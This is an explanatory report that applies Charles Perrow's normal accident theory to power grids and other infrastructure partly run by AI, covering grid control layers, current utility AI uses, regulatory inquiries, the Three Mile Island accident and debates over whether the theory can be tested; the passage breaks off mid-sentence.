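# Normal accident theory and AI-managed infrastructure

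## How infrastructure is controlled and what AI now does in it

Normal accident theory is a sociological account of why some hazardous systems have serious accidents however carefully people build and run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in 1984. He argued that when a system's parts interact in hidden ways and there is no slack between them, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that no designer foresaw. Power grids, logistics networks and communication networks may fit this description, and their owners have begun using artificial intelligence (AI) to help run them. Whether this changes the odds of an accident depends on what the AI can do to the equipment, and judging that requires knowing how these systems work without it.

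### Loops and layers

All of these systems run on control loops. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature of a room. A controller compares the reading with a target and works out a correction, which an actuator (a valve, switch or motor) carries out. The next reading reflects the change and goes back to the controller. This feedback lets the system correct for disturbances that nobody predicted. But if readings arrive late or the controller corrects too hard, each correction overshoots in the opposite direction from the last, and the loop makes the swings larger instead of damping them.

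A power grid needs fast control loops because its wires store almost no energy. Generation has to match consumption from moment to moment, and any mismatch changes the grid's frequency, which should stay at 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. When generation is too low, the spinning generators slow and the frequency falls. Engineers layer the controls by how fast they act.

| Layer | Time scale | What acts | How it chooses |
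| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protection | Milliseconds | Relays and circuit breakers | A fixed threshold, device by device |
| Frequency control | Seconds | Generator governors, batteries, a central balancing signal | A fixed formula |
| Dispatch | Minutes | The grid operator's software and control-room staff | An optimizer, with human judgement on top |
| Planning | Days to years | Engineers and schedulers | Forecasts, simulations and studies |

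The faster the layer, the less room there is for a person. A relay that detects a short circuit has to get a breaker open in roughly a tenth of a second or less, so nobody approves the action, and nobody did before computers either. Frequency control is nearly as mechanical. A governor with the common setting of 5 percent "droop" changes a generator's output in proportion to the frequency error:

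change in output ÷ rated output = −(1 ÷ 0.05) × (change in frequency ÷ normal frequency)

When the frequency of a 60-hertz grid falls by 0.06 hertz, or one part in a thousand, the governor adds 2 percent of the machine's rated output. Thousands of governors following the same formula share the adjustment without communicating with each other.

Dispatch is a different sort of problem, because many combinations of power plants can meet the same demand. Every few minutes the software looks for the cheapest one. If pᵢ is the output of plant i, cᵢ its cost and D the total demand, then in simplified form it solves:

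minimize Σ cᵢ(pᵢ), subject to Σ pᵢ = D, every pᵢ within its plant's limits, and the flow on every line below that line's rating

The N-1 rule sets further limits. It requires a grid with N elements (lines, transformers and generators) to survive the loss of any one of them without overloading the rest or starting a cascade. The software therefore checks both the current flows and those that would follow each credible single loss. If any of these flows would overload a line, the operator uses a more expensive mix of plants that avoids the overload. After a real loss, operators must promptly rearrange the system so that it could survive the next one.

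The N-1 rule is based on the assumption that elements usually fail one at a time. A grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 single losses to check but about 50 million pairs, so engineers study only the pairs they think might fail together, such as two lines on the same towers. The rule also covers only the loss of elements, not software that sends bad commands to healthy equipment.

Planning can also fail simply because the forecast is wrong. During the February 2021 cold spell in Texas, demand reached 69 gigawatts, exceeding the 67 gigawatts then considered an extreme winter peak. These figures come from *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025), a talk by a director at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government energy laboratory.

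### What counts as AI, and what it can do

Four different kinds of software are called AI or are closely related to it. One is the governor, which follows a fixed rule, so an engineer can read the formula and predict the output for any input. Another is the optimizer used in dispatch. Its answers may surprise people, but its goal and limits are written down, so anyone can inspect them.

A learned controller chooses its actions using a rule that machine learning has fitted to data or a simulation. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results, and shifts toward the actions that scored well. An adaptive learned controller keeps changing after it enters service. The rule is usually a large array of numbers, and engineers cannot tell from reading them what the controller will do in conditions unlike its training.

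A language-model agent is a program built around a model trained on text. It takes instructions in ordinary language, works out a series of steps and uses other software to carry them out. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the company that runs the grid for 90 percent of Texas's electric load, lists obstacles to using such models for grid work: little training data from the field, no safety guardrails, poor adaptation to physical principles, cybersecurity risks, and limits on how much text a model can handle at once. Language models have become far more capable since the review came out in August 2025. That progress reduces the concern about text limits more than the concern about physics, because a model can write fluently and still propose an infeasible power flow.

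Kroposki points out that energy companies have used AI for decades, starting with "expert systems" that copied the decisions of human specialists. So a reader learns little from the fact that a utility uses AI. What happens to the AI's output matters more, and we can separate four roles on that basis.

- **Forecasting.** The software predicts demand, weather, wind output or equipment failure.
- **Advising.** It ranks alarms or proposes an action, and a person decides.
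- **Acting within fixed limits.** It triggers equipment itself, but people have settled in advance which actions it may take, how large and for how long.
- **Acting in closed loop without approval.** It chooses among whatever the equipment can do, and the choice goes straight to the actuator.

Control engineers call any loop with feedback a "closed loop", even if it includes a person. From here on, this report uses the term in the narrower sense found in arguments about AI, to mean control in which the machine's output acts on the system without a person approving each action. Some software that acts within fixed limits also meets this definition. The last two roles differ in how much people specified beforehand, which is a matter of degree.

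Forecasting can affect how infrastructure operates, even though nobody would call a forecasting model a controller. A demand forecast often goes directly into the dispatch software, which then adjusts the output of power plants. If the forecast is badly wrong, the plants may produce too much or too little power.

### Forecasts and advice in the control room

ERCOT's review lists two machine-learning tools in use at ERCOT as of August 2025. One forecasts the charge held in grid batteries and the demand of large flexible customers. The other flags unusual price spikes in the electricity market. Neither tool operates equipment. ERCOT also expects AI to improve "real-time control" and to give operators recommendations at critical moments, but the review presents these as opportunities rather than current uses.

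The financial benefit of AI is also clearest in forecasting. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, announced in September 2026 that it would use a Google weather model to improve its demand forecasts. According to Utility Dive, a trade publication, the utility's finance chief said that a one-degree error can shift demand by about 100 megawatts and that emergency power to cover a shortfall can cost up to $100,000 an hour. Santee Cooper also plans to have AI agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously. It declined to say which processes, but said that people would remain responsible for accountability and risk management.

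Advisory tools for control rooms are mostly at an earlier stage. They usually help operators handle the large numbers of alarms that even ordinary weather can set off. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has built a language-model tool called aLLarMa that lets operators ask about alarms in plain English and returns a summary with the critical ones first. EPRI (2026) offered it free for testing in April. The National Laboratory of the Rockies has a comparable dashboard, which Choi, in *Control Room of the Future*, describes as federally funded and running on a local AI model. Its stated purposes include giving operators real-time guidance.

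OATI, which sells software to grid operators, convened a panel on field experience with such tools at a 2026 engineering conference in Montreal, with speakers from the California grid operator and a national laboratory. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, though a vendor's account, concedes that in this industry "a single wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage". The warning is fair for tools that only advise, because an operator with seconds to decide may approve a confidently worded suggestion without checking it much.

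### Acting within limits

The clearest example of software that does more than advise is used by customers of the grid. Emerald AI sells a system that helps data centers cut their electricity use when a utility asks. The software turns the utility's request into targets for computing, cooling, batteries and backup generators. The utility and the data center agree beforehand on the largest cut, the shortest notice, how often cuts can happen and how long they can last. The data center also sets minimums that protect its critical work under all circumstances. Emerald AI's head of product told Utility Dive in June 2026 that utilities "retain full dispatch authority" and that the software does not directly control either side's operations.

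This description comes from the company and covers only the design. A contract between one utility and one customer does not establish how well the limits hold up when many data centers respond to the same request at once.

### New York asks its utilities

Regulators also have trouble seeing all this. On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission, which oversees the state's utilities, opened an inquiry into how gas, water and electric companies use AI, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (2026). The order requires each utility to file a complete inventory of its AI uses and disclose its policies for them. The Commission will then compare those policies with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. Utilities must report twice a year, with the first report due within 60 days, according to The News International's *New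 York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

The known uses of AI in New York's utilities are modest, and all involve forecasting, analysis or advice. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modeling and customer service. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to spot equipment problems early and to improve inspection and mapping. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyze drone images of vegetation, and National Grid has a system that helps find spare capacity for large new customers. But the Commission said that the true extent of AI in utility operations "remains unclear", so these examples don't rule out a learned controller somewhere in the state's substations.

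The order defines an AI system as one that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which covers all four roles. Utilities must also state what type of model they use, classical machine learning or generative AI. But model type is a poor guide to danger. A simple classifier connected to a breaker can black out a neighborhood, which makes it more dangerous than an advanced language model that only drafts letters. The inventories will be most useful if they show where each output goes.

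New York has little federal guidance to follow. EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove*, which covers a similar proceeding in Arizona, reports that there is no federal rulebook for AI in grid operations and predicts that consensus on one will take years.

### The Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy has bigger ambitions. Its Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order in November 2025, aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research and engineering within a decade. One of its 26 official challenges is the power grid. The department's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) sets a target of making decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving electricity cost and reliability by "up to 10 percent". The technical document released alongside it, as quoted in POWER Magazine's *DOE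 Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges* (2026), gives the figure as "at least 10%". Because the two documents disagree on whether 10% is a maximum or a minimum, the figure is best read as an aspiration.

The technical document names reinforcement learning as a method and grid operations as a field of use, so learned control is within the program's scope. It also describes utilities as having little tolerance for risk. By October 2026 the program's first-year cohort had reached 297 projects across all fields, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). These are research awards, and the first phase is meant to find promising pathways, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). A typical grid award went to Arizona State University, whose team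 will build a tool to pick out the critical scenarios from thousands involving demand and extreme weather, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026).

The largest gap between what a project is designed to do and what officials say it could do concerns GridFM, a "foundation model" for the grid, which is a large model that engineers can adapt to many tasks. Brookhaven Lab, the national laboratory leading the project, has $14.2 million over three years to build a version that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours. The scenarios mainly involve adding new loads, and the main aim is to plan grid expansion faster. But at the launch on September 1, 2026, the laboratory's director spoke of the need to react "in real time" when something goes wrong (Harrington, 2026, *Brookhaven Lab leads artificial intelligence project for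 energy grid innovation*). An assistant secretary of energy said there that the platform could help utilities make instantaneous decisions about load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to save supply for the rest. She also said that AI can reduce the need for such cuts by more than half, but she cited no trial. A tool that takes a day to run its scenarios belongs to the planning layer, and adapting it to a layer that works in minutes or seconds would be a new engineering project with its own hazards.

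### Beyond the grid

Logistics and communication networks have the same layered structure and have long used automation. Internet routers send traffic around a broken link by following a fixed protocol. Sorting machines in a parcel hub divert each package when a scanner reads its label. Nobody approves these actions individually, and none of them needs machine learning.

It is harder to establish how far learned software has entered such loops. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications. The benefits they describe as already visible include real-time supply-chain analytics and faster detection of weaknesses in operational technology, the hardware and software that runs physical equipment. Those uses inform decisions,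 but they do not amount to AI running a port or a telephone network. New York's order does not provide evidence about ports or telephone networks either, since it covers gas, water and electric utilities.

The grid examples only partly support the paper's broader claim that infrastructure relies on AI for its core operations. Forecasting is core to running a grid, but none of the power-sector tools described above controls a grid in closed loop. Pendleton and colleagues' view of where infrastructure is heading is better supported. They note that utilities connected their systems to the internet gradually in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since, and they expect AI to displace human labor in a way that leaves fewer chances to intervene. A tool can move from advising to acting just as gradually, for instance when a utility decides that operators approve nearly every suggestion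 and stops requiring their approval.

Perrow argued that systems with hidden interactions and no slack will eventually have accidents nobody foresaw. Does his argument hold for power grids, logistics and communication networks that AI partly runs? If so, can better organizations, better tools or different designs prevent those accidents, or only make them rarer and smaller?

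## What Perrow means by a normal accident

In 1979 the commission investigating the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania asked Perrow, a sociologist who wrote about organizations, for a paper. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, the article he published in 1981, already contains most of his theory. His terms are easiest to understand through the accident.

### Three Mile Island

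The plant had two loops of water. In the primary loop, water under high pressure ran through the reactor core and picked up its heat. That heat boiled the water in the secondary loop, and the steam drove a turbine. A tank on the primary loop, the pressurizer, normally held half water and half steam. The steam kept the pressure steady and absorbed shocks.

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, several things went wrong within thirteen seconds. Perrow counted four failures, which a review of *Normal Accidents* for an Ohio University course lists in order:

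1. The pumps feeding the secondary loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked into the system that worked some valves. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but a reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down.
2. Emergency pumps started, but no water got through because the valves on their lines were closed. Maintenance staff had closed them for a test two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two warning lights.
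3. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let off pressure, as it should have, and then stuck open.
4. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

Cooling water was now pouring out of the primary loop without anyone knowing. The vessel around the core had no water-level gauge because, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains, it was always full in normal operation, so operators relied on the level in the pressurizer. But as the pressure fell, water in the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level there rose while the loop was losing water. The pressurizer gauge was working correctly, but a high reading no longer meant that water covered the core.

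The operators' training then led them to make things worse. Two minutes into the accident, emergency injection pumps had automatically begun adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill up completely, or "go solid", because without the steam cushion a pressure shock can break pipes. They saw it filling, so they cut the injection back. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, 700 gallons a minute were then leaving through the stuck valve and more than 100 through a drain line, while 50 were coming in.

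There were other clues, but each had an innocent explanation. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, but the valve had already been leaking for weeks. A spike in reactor pressure looked like a faulty instrument, and some instruments were faulty. So many alarms went off that the operators had to silence some, and at one point the computer's printout ran an hour and a half behind. After two hours and twenty-two minutes, someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) credits someone who had just arrived in the control room. By then the core was severely damaged, and over half of it melted.

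### Were the operators to blame?

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it said this did not explain the fundamental causes, and its findings include deficient training. Perrow thought even this verdict blamed the operators too much.

Perrow's best evidence is how the experts handled the same problem. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the injection. They were luckier, because the reactor was running at 9 percent of capacity and they soon found the valve. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, then drafted a warning against cutting injection too early. The company didn't send it out until after Three Mile Island, more than a year later, partly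 because other experts there feared that leaving the injection on would fill the pressurizer completely with water. Some months after the warning went out, operators at another plant followed the new instructions, which proved dangerous, and the experts revised them back toward the old ones. The right response depends on the kind of leak, and operators have to choose before they know which kind they have.

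That is a good defense of the operators, but it gives less support to the claim that nobody foresaw the accident. The Babcock & Wilcox engineers had seen the danger, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, had separately described much the same sequence in a report. Perrow answered that such warnings stand out only afterwards. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and it had no reasonable system for analyzing them. This is a weaker claim than the original one, because better sorting might have helped someone pick out the right warning in time.

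### System accidents and component failure accidents

Perrow defined a normal accident, which he also called a system accident, as "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures" (quoted in a 1985 review of his book in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*). At Three Mile Island, the operators could easily have handled any of the four failures alone, but the combination produced a situation they could not understand until it was too late. In a component failure accident, by contrast, a single part or a foreseeable chain of parts fails.

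The kind of accident depends on whether anyone could have anticipated how the failures would combine, and whether the people on the spot could work it out in time. It doesn't depend on how many parts broke or how severe the harm was. Perrow's book, *Normal Accidents* (1984, with a new edition in 1999), gives the example of a crane that drops its load on a boiler. Two things break, and the crane operator knows exactly why. Similarly, a collapsing dam can kill thousands through a plain component failure.

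Component failure accidents are far more common, and Perrow regarded them as preventable. His theory is about the remainder.

### Interactive complexity

In the 1981 article Perrow treated "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as the same thing. The book distinguishes them, and the theory depends on the difference. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned, hidden or unfamiliar ways. *Accidents, Normal* lists eight features of complex systems and their opposites in linear ones. The last column gives an example of each complex feature.

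| Complex | Linear | Example of the complex feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proximity | Spatial segregation | A ship's oil tank shares a wall with its pump room |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections | One bundle of wires serves several aircraft systems |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | A chemical plant heats one stage with waste heat from another |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | Only very pure water can go through a turbine loop |
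| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | A high pressurizer level makes operators cut injection, more water boils, and the level rises further |
| Multiple, interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls | The pumps that cool the core also fill the pressurizer |
| Indirect information | Direct information | A light shows the signal sent to a valve instead of the valve's position |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | Engineers learn after an accident that lowering fuel pressure does not always lower the temperature |

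Proximity can connect parts that were never meant to affect each other. *Normal Accidents* describes a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, that scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat and flowed faster, until it reached a seal around a shaft and leaked into the engine room next door, where it evaporated and exploded. Proximity also caused trouble during the rescue. When firefighters opened a door, a series of explosions drove them back. They blamed gas from the oil, but the cause was three supposedly empty gas cylinders that someone had reasonably stored behind the door.

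The common-mode example is an aircraft fire, and Collins quotes the account of it from Perrow's book in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*. The fire started where a chafed bundle of wires passed behind a coffee maker. A short circuit sent the coffee maker's much larger current into the bundle and burned the insulation off other wires. The warning lights did not come on, and the crew had to land without flaps, reverse thrust or anti-skid brakes.

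A system can be complicated or high-tech without being "complex" in this sense. Building a fighter plane is complicated, but Perrow classed it as linear because the steps follow one another in a planned and visible order. He also warned against treating the distinction as all or nothing. Most interactions are linear even in a nuclear plant, and even a simple system has some complex ones, if only because a storm or flood can hit many parts at once.

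### Tight coupling

Tight coupling is the absence of slack, delay or substitutes between parts, so that trouble in one quickly reaches the next. Perrow's list has six features:

- Processes cannot wait.
- The steps have a fixed order.
- Only one method will reach the goal.
- There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.
- Buffers and backups exist only where designers put them.
- The same is true of substitutes.

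The last two matter most in an emergency, because they limit how far people can improvise.

Time is the easiest feature of tight coupling to measure. Perrow noted that the steam generators in Babcock & Wilcox's design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other firms' designs. The company's design also let the reactor keep running when the turbine stopped, which avoided expensive downtime. People often choose tight coupling for reasons like this, which make sense in ordinary operation.

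Coupling is also a matter of degree. During the recovery at Three Mile Island, staff kept coolant circulating with two pumps that were not designed to cool the core. One soon failed, but the other lasted for days. So even that plant had some accidental slack, though it would be unwise to count on such slack.

### The chart

Perrow charted about two dozen kinds of system, with one of the two properties on each axis. One example from each quadrant shows the logic.

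| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can pause the water once a wall gives way. But it is clear what is happening, so even a terrible dam failure is a component failure accident. In a university, students, departments and budgets affect each other in ways that no dean could predict, and *Accidents, Normal* points out that universities even value this. Little harm follows because universities are loosely coupled, so somebody can cover for an absent teacher or delay a bad decision. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and managers can stop the line while they fix it. Of these four, only the nuclear plant combines unexpected interactions with no time to work them out,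 and this is the quadrant where Perrow expected system accidents.

Systems can move on the chart. Perrow thought that air traffic control had become less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in narrow, separate lanes, and that the jet engine was more linear than the piston engine it replaced. He placed systems by judgement instead of measurement, which makes the theory harder to test. The chart also includes power grids, but where they belong on it now is a separate question.

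### The argument for inevitability

Perrow's argument can be written as four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Parts fail.** He used the acronym DEPOSE for the places where failures start: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. None of these is ever perfect.
2. **Failures can interact.** Two faults that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.
3. **In a complex system, the possible interactions are too many and too well hidden for anyone to foresee them all.** Some dangerous ones will therefore have no safeguard.
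4. **Tight coupling removes the time to recover.** The trouble spreads before anyone understands it.

So a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a system accident, even if such accidents are rare.

Counting the possible combinations of failures gives some support to the claim about foresight. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so a system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If an accident takes four failures, as at Three Mile Island, there are 3,921,225 combinations to check. That plant had far more than 100 parts, since an operator there estimated that it had one or two thousand valves alone.

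But most of these combinations are harmless, and engineers don't have to check them one at a time. They can also build the system so that most parts cannot affect each other. If they divide the 100 parts into ten sealed-off groups of ten, only 450 pairs and 1,200 triples remain within the groups. Linear systems limit interactions in roughly this way, which is why Perrow's argument doesn't apply to every large system.

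Perrow's argument depends mostly on the claim that people cannot foresee all the dangerous interactions in a system. Hardly anyone disputes that parts fail or that failures can combine. Tight coupling alone does not make a system prone to normal accidents, since a dam is tightly coupled but its interactions are not hidden. For accidents to be inevitable, some dangerous interactions must also stay hidden however long people look for them.

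A small calculation shows why that last condition matters. Suppose the chance of a system accident is p per plant per year, and stays the same. The chance of at least one accident in T plant-years is then:

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

If a plant has a one in a thousand chance of an accident each year, its chance of having one in 40 years is about 4 percent, while the chance of at least one across a fleet of 100 such plants is about 98 percent. "Inevitable" therefore reasonably describes an accident somewhere in the industry, but not one at a particular plant. If engineers learn from near misses and keep lowering the yearly risk, even the fleet's total risk need not approach certainty. Perrow allowed for this, writing that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled had become less so, and that nuclear plants might too. His claim applies to systems as they are built at a given time,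 but *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calls even that "unnecessarily pessimistic".

### What "normal" does not mean

Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built. The word has caused a lot of confusion. He did not mean that the accidents are frequent. In *Normal Accidents* he compared them to death, which is normal for people although each of us dies only once. He wavered on how rare they are, calling them "infrequent, but far from rare" in 1981 and "uncommon, even rare" in the book. He also did not mean that anyone could predict a particular accident, or that the public should put up with it.

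He also refused to call several of the most famous industrial disasters normal accidents. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by his figures, and in 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. *Accidents, Normal* excludes both because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes.

Perrow found it harder to classify Fukushima, where three Japanese reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011. The summary of his November 2011 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* used the disaster to illustrate what normal accidents can lead to. A year later, the plant's owner, TEPCO, admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) then concluded that Fukushima was not a normal accident. He wrote that complexity and coupling had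 "aided" it, but that management failures had caused it.

The 2012 essay defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway. This definition is stricter than the book's, because it depends on how people behaved as well as on how the failures combined. Three Mile Island might not meet it. Perrow himself wrote that the people running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, and that three auxiliary pumps had been out of service in violation of federal rules. The book's definition is more useful because it lets an accident count as a system accident even if some of the people involved were careless, as long as the failures combined in a way that nobody anticipated or understood in time.

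### Why catastrophes are rarer still

Bhopal changed the theory even though Perrow didn't count it as a normal accident. He observed that hundreds of chemical plants had been capable of such a disaster for decades, yet there had been only one Bhopal. His explanation was that an accident becomes a catastrophe only if other conditions are met. There must be a large amount of toxic or explosive material, and the right wind or a spark. People must live nearby, in houses that let the gas in, with no warning and no idea what it is. The emergency response must also fail.

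The death toll from an accident can drop sharply when one of the conditions for catastrophe is missing. When a chemical plant at Flixborough in England blew up in 1974, it was a Saturday, so few workers were in and most of the townspeople were out shopping. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly but weren't. Much of this was luck, but safety planners can also work on the conditions for catastrophe, even where they can't prevent the accident.

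### Who should be in control?

Perrow thought it was hard to organize a plant to prevent such accidents, because complexity and tight coupling require contradictory things of an organization. Where coupling is tight, failures spread fast and the response has to be quick and coordinated, so control should belong to the people at the top, who alone can see the state of the whole system. Where interactions are complex, the people working next to the trouble need the freedom to depart from procedure, because the first signs are small and odd and only they are likely to make sense of them.

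In three of Perrow's four quadrants, the demands for central and decentralized control do not conflict. A dam can have central control, a university can do without it, and an assembly line works either way. A nuclear plant needs both kinds of control at once, which Perrow called "difficult, and perhaps impossible". In practice, he found that risky systems leaned toward central control, which designers and managers tend to prefer anyway. Three Mile Island shows the danger of this, because the operators obeyed a sensible central rule against going solid in a situation its writers had not anticipated.

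### Abandon, scale back or redesign

Perrow saw no way for management to resolve this conflict, so his remedies concern the systems themselves. For systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, *Accidents, Normal* gives three options: abandon the system, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled. In the book he wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. For other systems, according to Collins's summary, the benefits justify accepting some accidents while continuing to reduce the risk.

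These recommendations depend on how bad the worst accident could be, who would suffer, and what the alternatives cost, as well as on the inevitability argument, because a system accident in a harmless system is only a nuisance. Perrow gave particular weight to bystanders and future generations, who never agreed to the risk. His discussion of economic consequences was weaker. The *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* review, though favorable, called it "vague and superficial", and noted that he considered the disruption from giving up nuclear power serious but possibly better than a contaminated region.

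In 1981 Perrow described electricity distribution as "fairly benign", though still able to cause considerable harm. Modern societies can't abandon their power grids, and scaling them back sharply would be very costly, so redesign is the most practical of his three options.

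## Whether the theory can be tested

Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgement. Critics soon asked how anyone could show that he had misplaced one, and what record of accidents, or of years without them, would count against his theory.

### Two axes without a scale

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that Perrow's concepts are too poorly defined for anyone to be sure which accidents the theory covers. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) found similar ambiguity in the rival research on high-reliability organizations.

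The assembly line illustrates the problem. Perrow called it loosely coupled, but the sociologist John Downer, in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), calls it tightly coupled because one fault halts everything. Both are right, since Perrow was considering whether trouble can wait and Downer whether a stoppage spreads. Downer is defending the theory, so this isn't a hostile misreading. Perrow's lists of features don't settle the matter because he never said how much each feature should count.

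Accidents are just as hard to classify. In his book, Perrow counted failures of the DC-10 airliner's cargo door as normal accidents, but Downer reclassifies them as component failure accidents because one flawed latch was enough to cause them.

Silvast and Kelman (2013) point out in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that the answer can also depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. If the system at Three Mile Island is only the plant, several failures combined in a way that nobody in the control room understood. If it also includes the reactor's manufacturer, people inside the system had foreseen the danger, but their warning didn't get out in time. An analyst who picks the boundary after the accident can therefore reach either answer.

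### Inevitable but rare

Silvast and Kelman also argue that no safe record, however long, rules out a normal accident tomorrow. They are right, so a safe record can't refute the claim that an accident will happen eventually, but it can test a claim about the rate. If a type of plant has run for T plant-years without a system accident, the highest yearly risk per plant that fits the record at 95 percent confidence is about 3 ÷ T. A thousand plant-years without an accident therefore rule out a yearly risk much above 0.3 percent at that confidence level. They don't rule out 0.1 percent, which would still make an accident somewhere in a large fleet very likely over a few decades.

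Perrow did once point to a particular event in advance. In the 1999 edition of his book, he wrote that Y2K, the failure of old software to read dates after 1999, "could be the quintessential Normal Accident". It wasn't one, and according to *Keeping the Lights On* (Brown, 2018), an article comparing the two schools in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, people fixed the problem beforehand. A defender of Perrow can credit the repairs, but a critic can reply that if programmers could find and repair the dangerous faults, the interactions were less hidden than Perrow thought. The outcome doesn't refute Perrow, because he wrote only that Y2K "could" be such an accident.

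Silvast and Kelman conclude that the theory doesn't appear to be falsifiable, but that designers should use it anyway because, even if it is a truism, society does not act on it. That is a fair reason to teach the theory, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide which of two control systems is safer. That decision requires a comparative claim that evidence could contradict: among systems with similar hazards, those that are more complex and more tightly coupled have more system accidents.

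### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, challenged the theory's best example. He argued that management failures, particularly failures to communicate information, readily explain the accident, and that the same explanation fits a wide variety of other disasters, while Perrow's fits relatively few. He also thought Perrow wanted to shift blame away from the operators, and noted that blaming management does this equally well. A chapter from the US National Academies similarly attributes the accident to hard-to-handle machinery, poorly trained or incompetent operators, and regulation that lulled management into neglecting its responsibilities.

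Downer develops Perrow's answer about hindsight by arguing that each failure in a normal accident is one of the routine problems of a working plant, so there is no distinct signal for anyone to miss. This explanation fits the repair tag and the stuck valve well, but it fits poorly with the warning that the Babcock & Wilcox engineers had drafted. I therefore think Hopkins is more convincing on whether anyone could have prevented the accident, and Perrow on whether the operators could have understood it that morning.

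Downer has a better reply to the complaint that the theory covers few accidents. Perrow never claimed that it covered most of them, and a small class of unavoidable accidents matters a great deal if those accidents are terrible. Downer answers the complaint about ambiguity by saying that the normal accident is an ideal type, which can be useful even when people disagree about particular cases. That is true, but anyone testing the theory still needs a rule for deciding which accidents count as normal.

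### Refineries and light switches

Few people have tried to write such a rule, but Frederick Wolf wrote one for oil refineries. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes how Wolf modeled a refinery as processing units, the pipes between them and the points where they connect. He used this model to build an index of complexity that estimated the maximum number of states the refinery could be in. Complex, tightly coupled refineries had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material.

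This is the most direct support for the comparative version, but an index built from units, pipes and connections will tend to be higher where there is more equipment, and more equipment means more places to leak. Most leaks are presumably component failures. To support Perrow's theory in particular, a study would have to show that the extra accidents came from unexpected combinations of failures.

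*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) reports a statistically significant relation (p = 0.01) between the resources available to a refinery and its record of accidental releases, in a sample of 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself. On that reading, coupling is easier to change than Perrow's chart suggests. But the reading also concedes a point to Hopkins, because if cutting the budget tightens the coupling, "the system was too tightly coupled" and "management failed" can describe the same fact.

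Sammarco, an engineer at a US government mining-safety laboratory, wanted to measure complexity before anyone builds the system. His worry was computerized mining machines, some of which had moved unexpectedly and injured or killed people. He drew a system's requirements as a graph, with an arrow wherever one variable depends on another, and calculated 15 metrics from it. One of them, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the graph:

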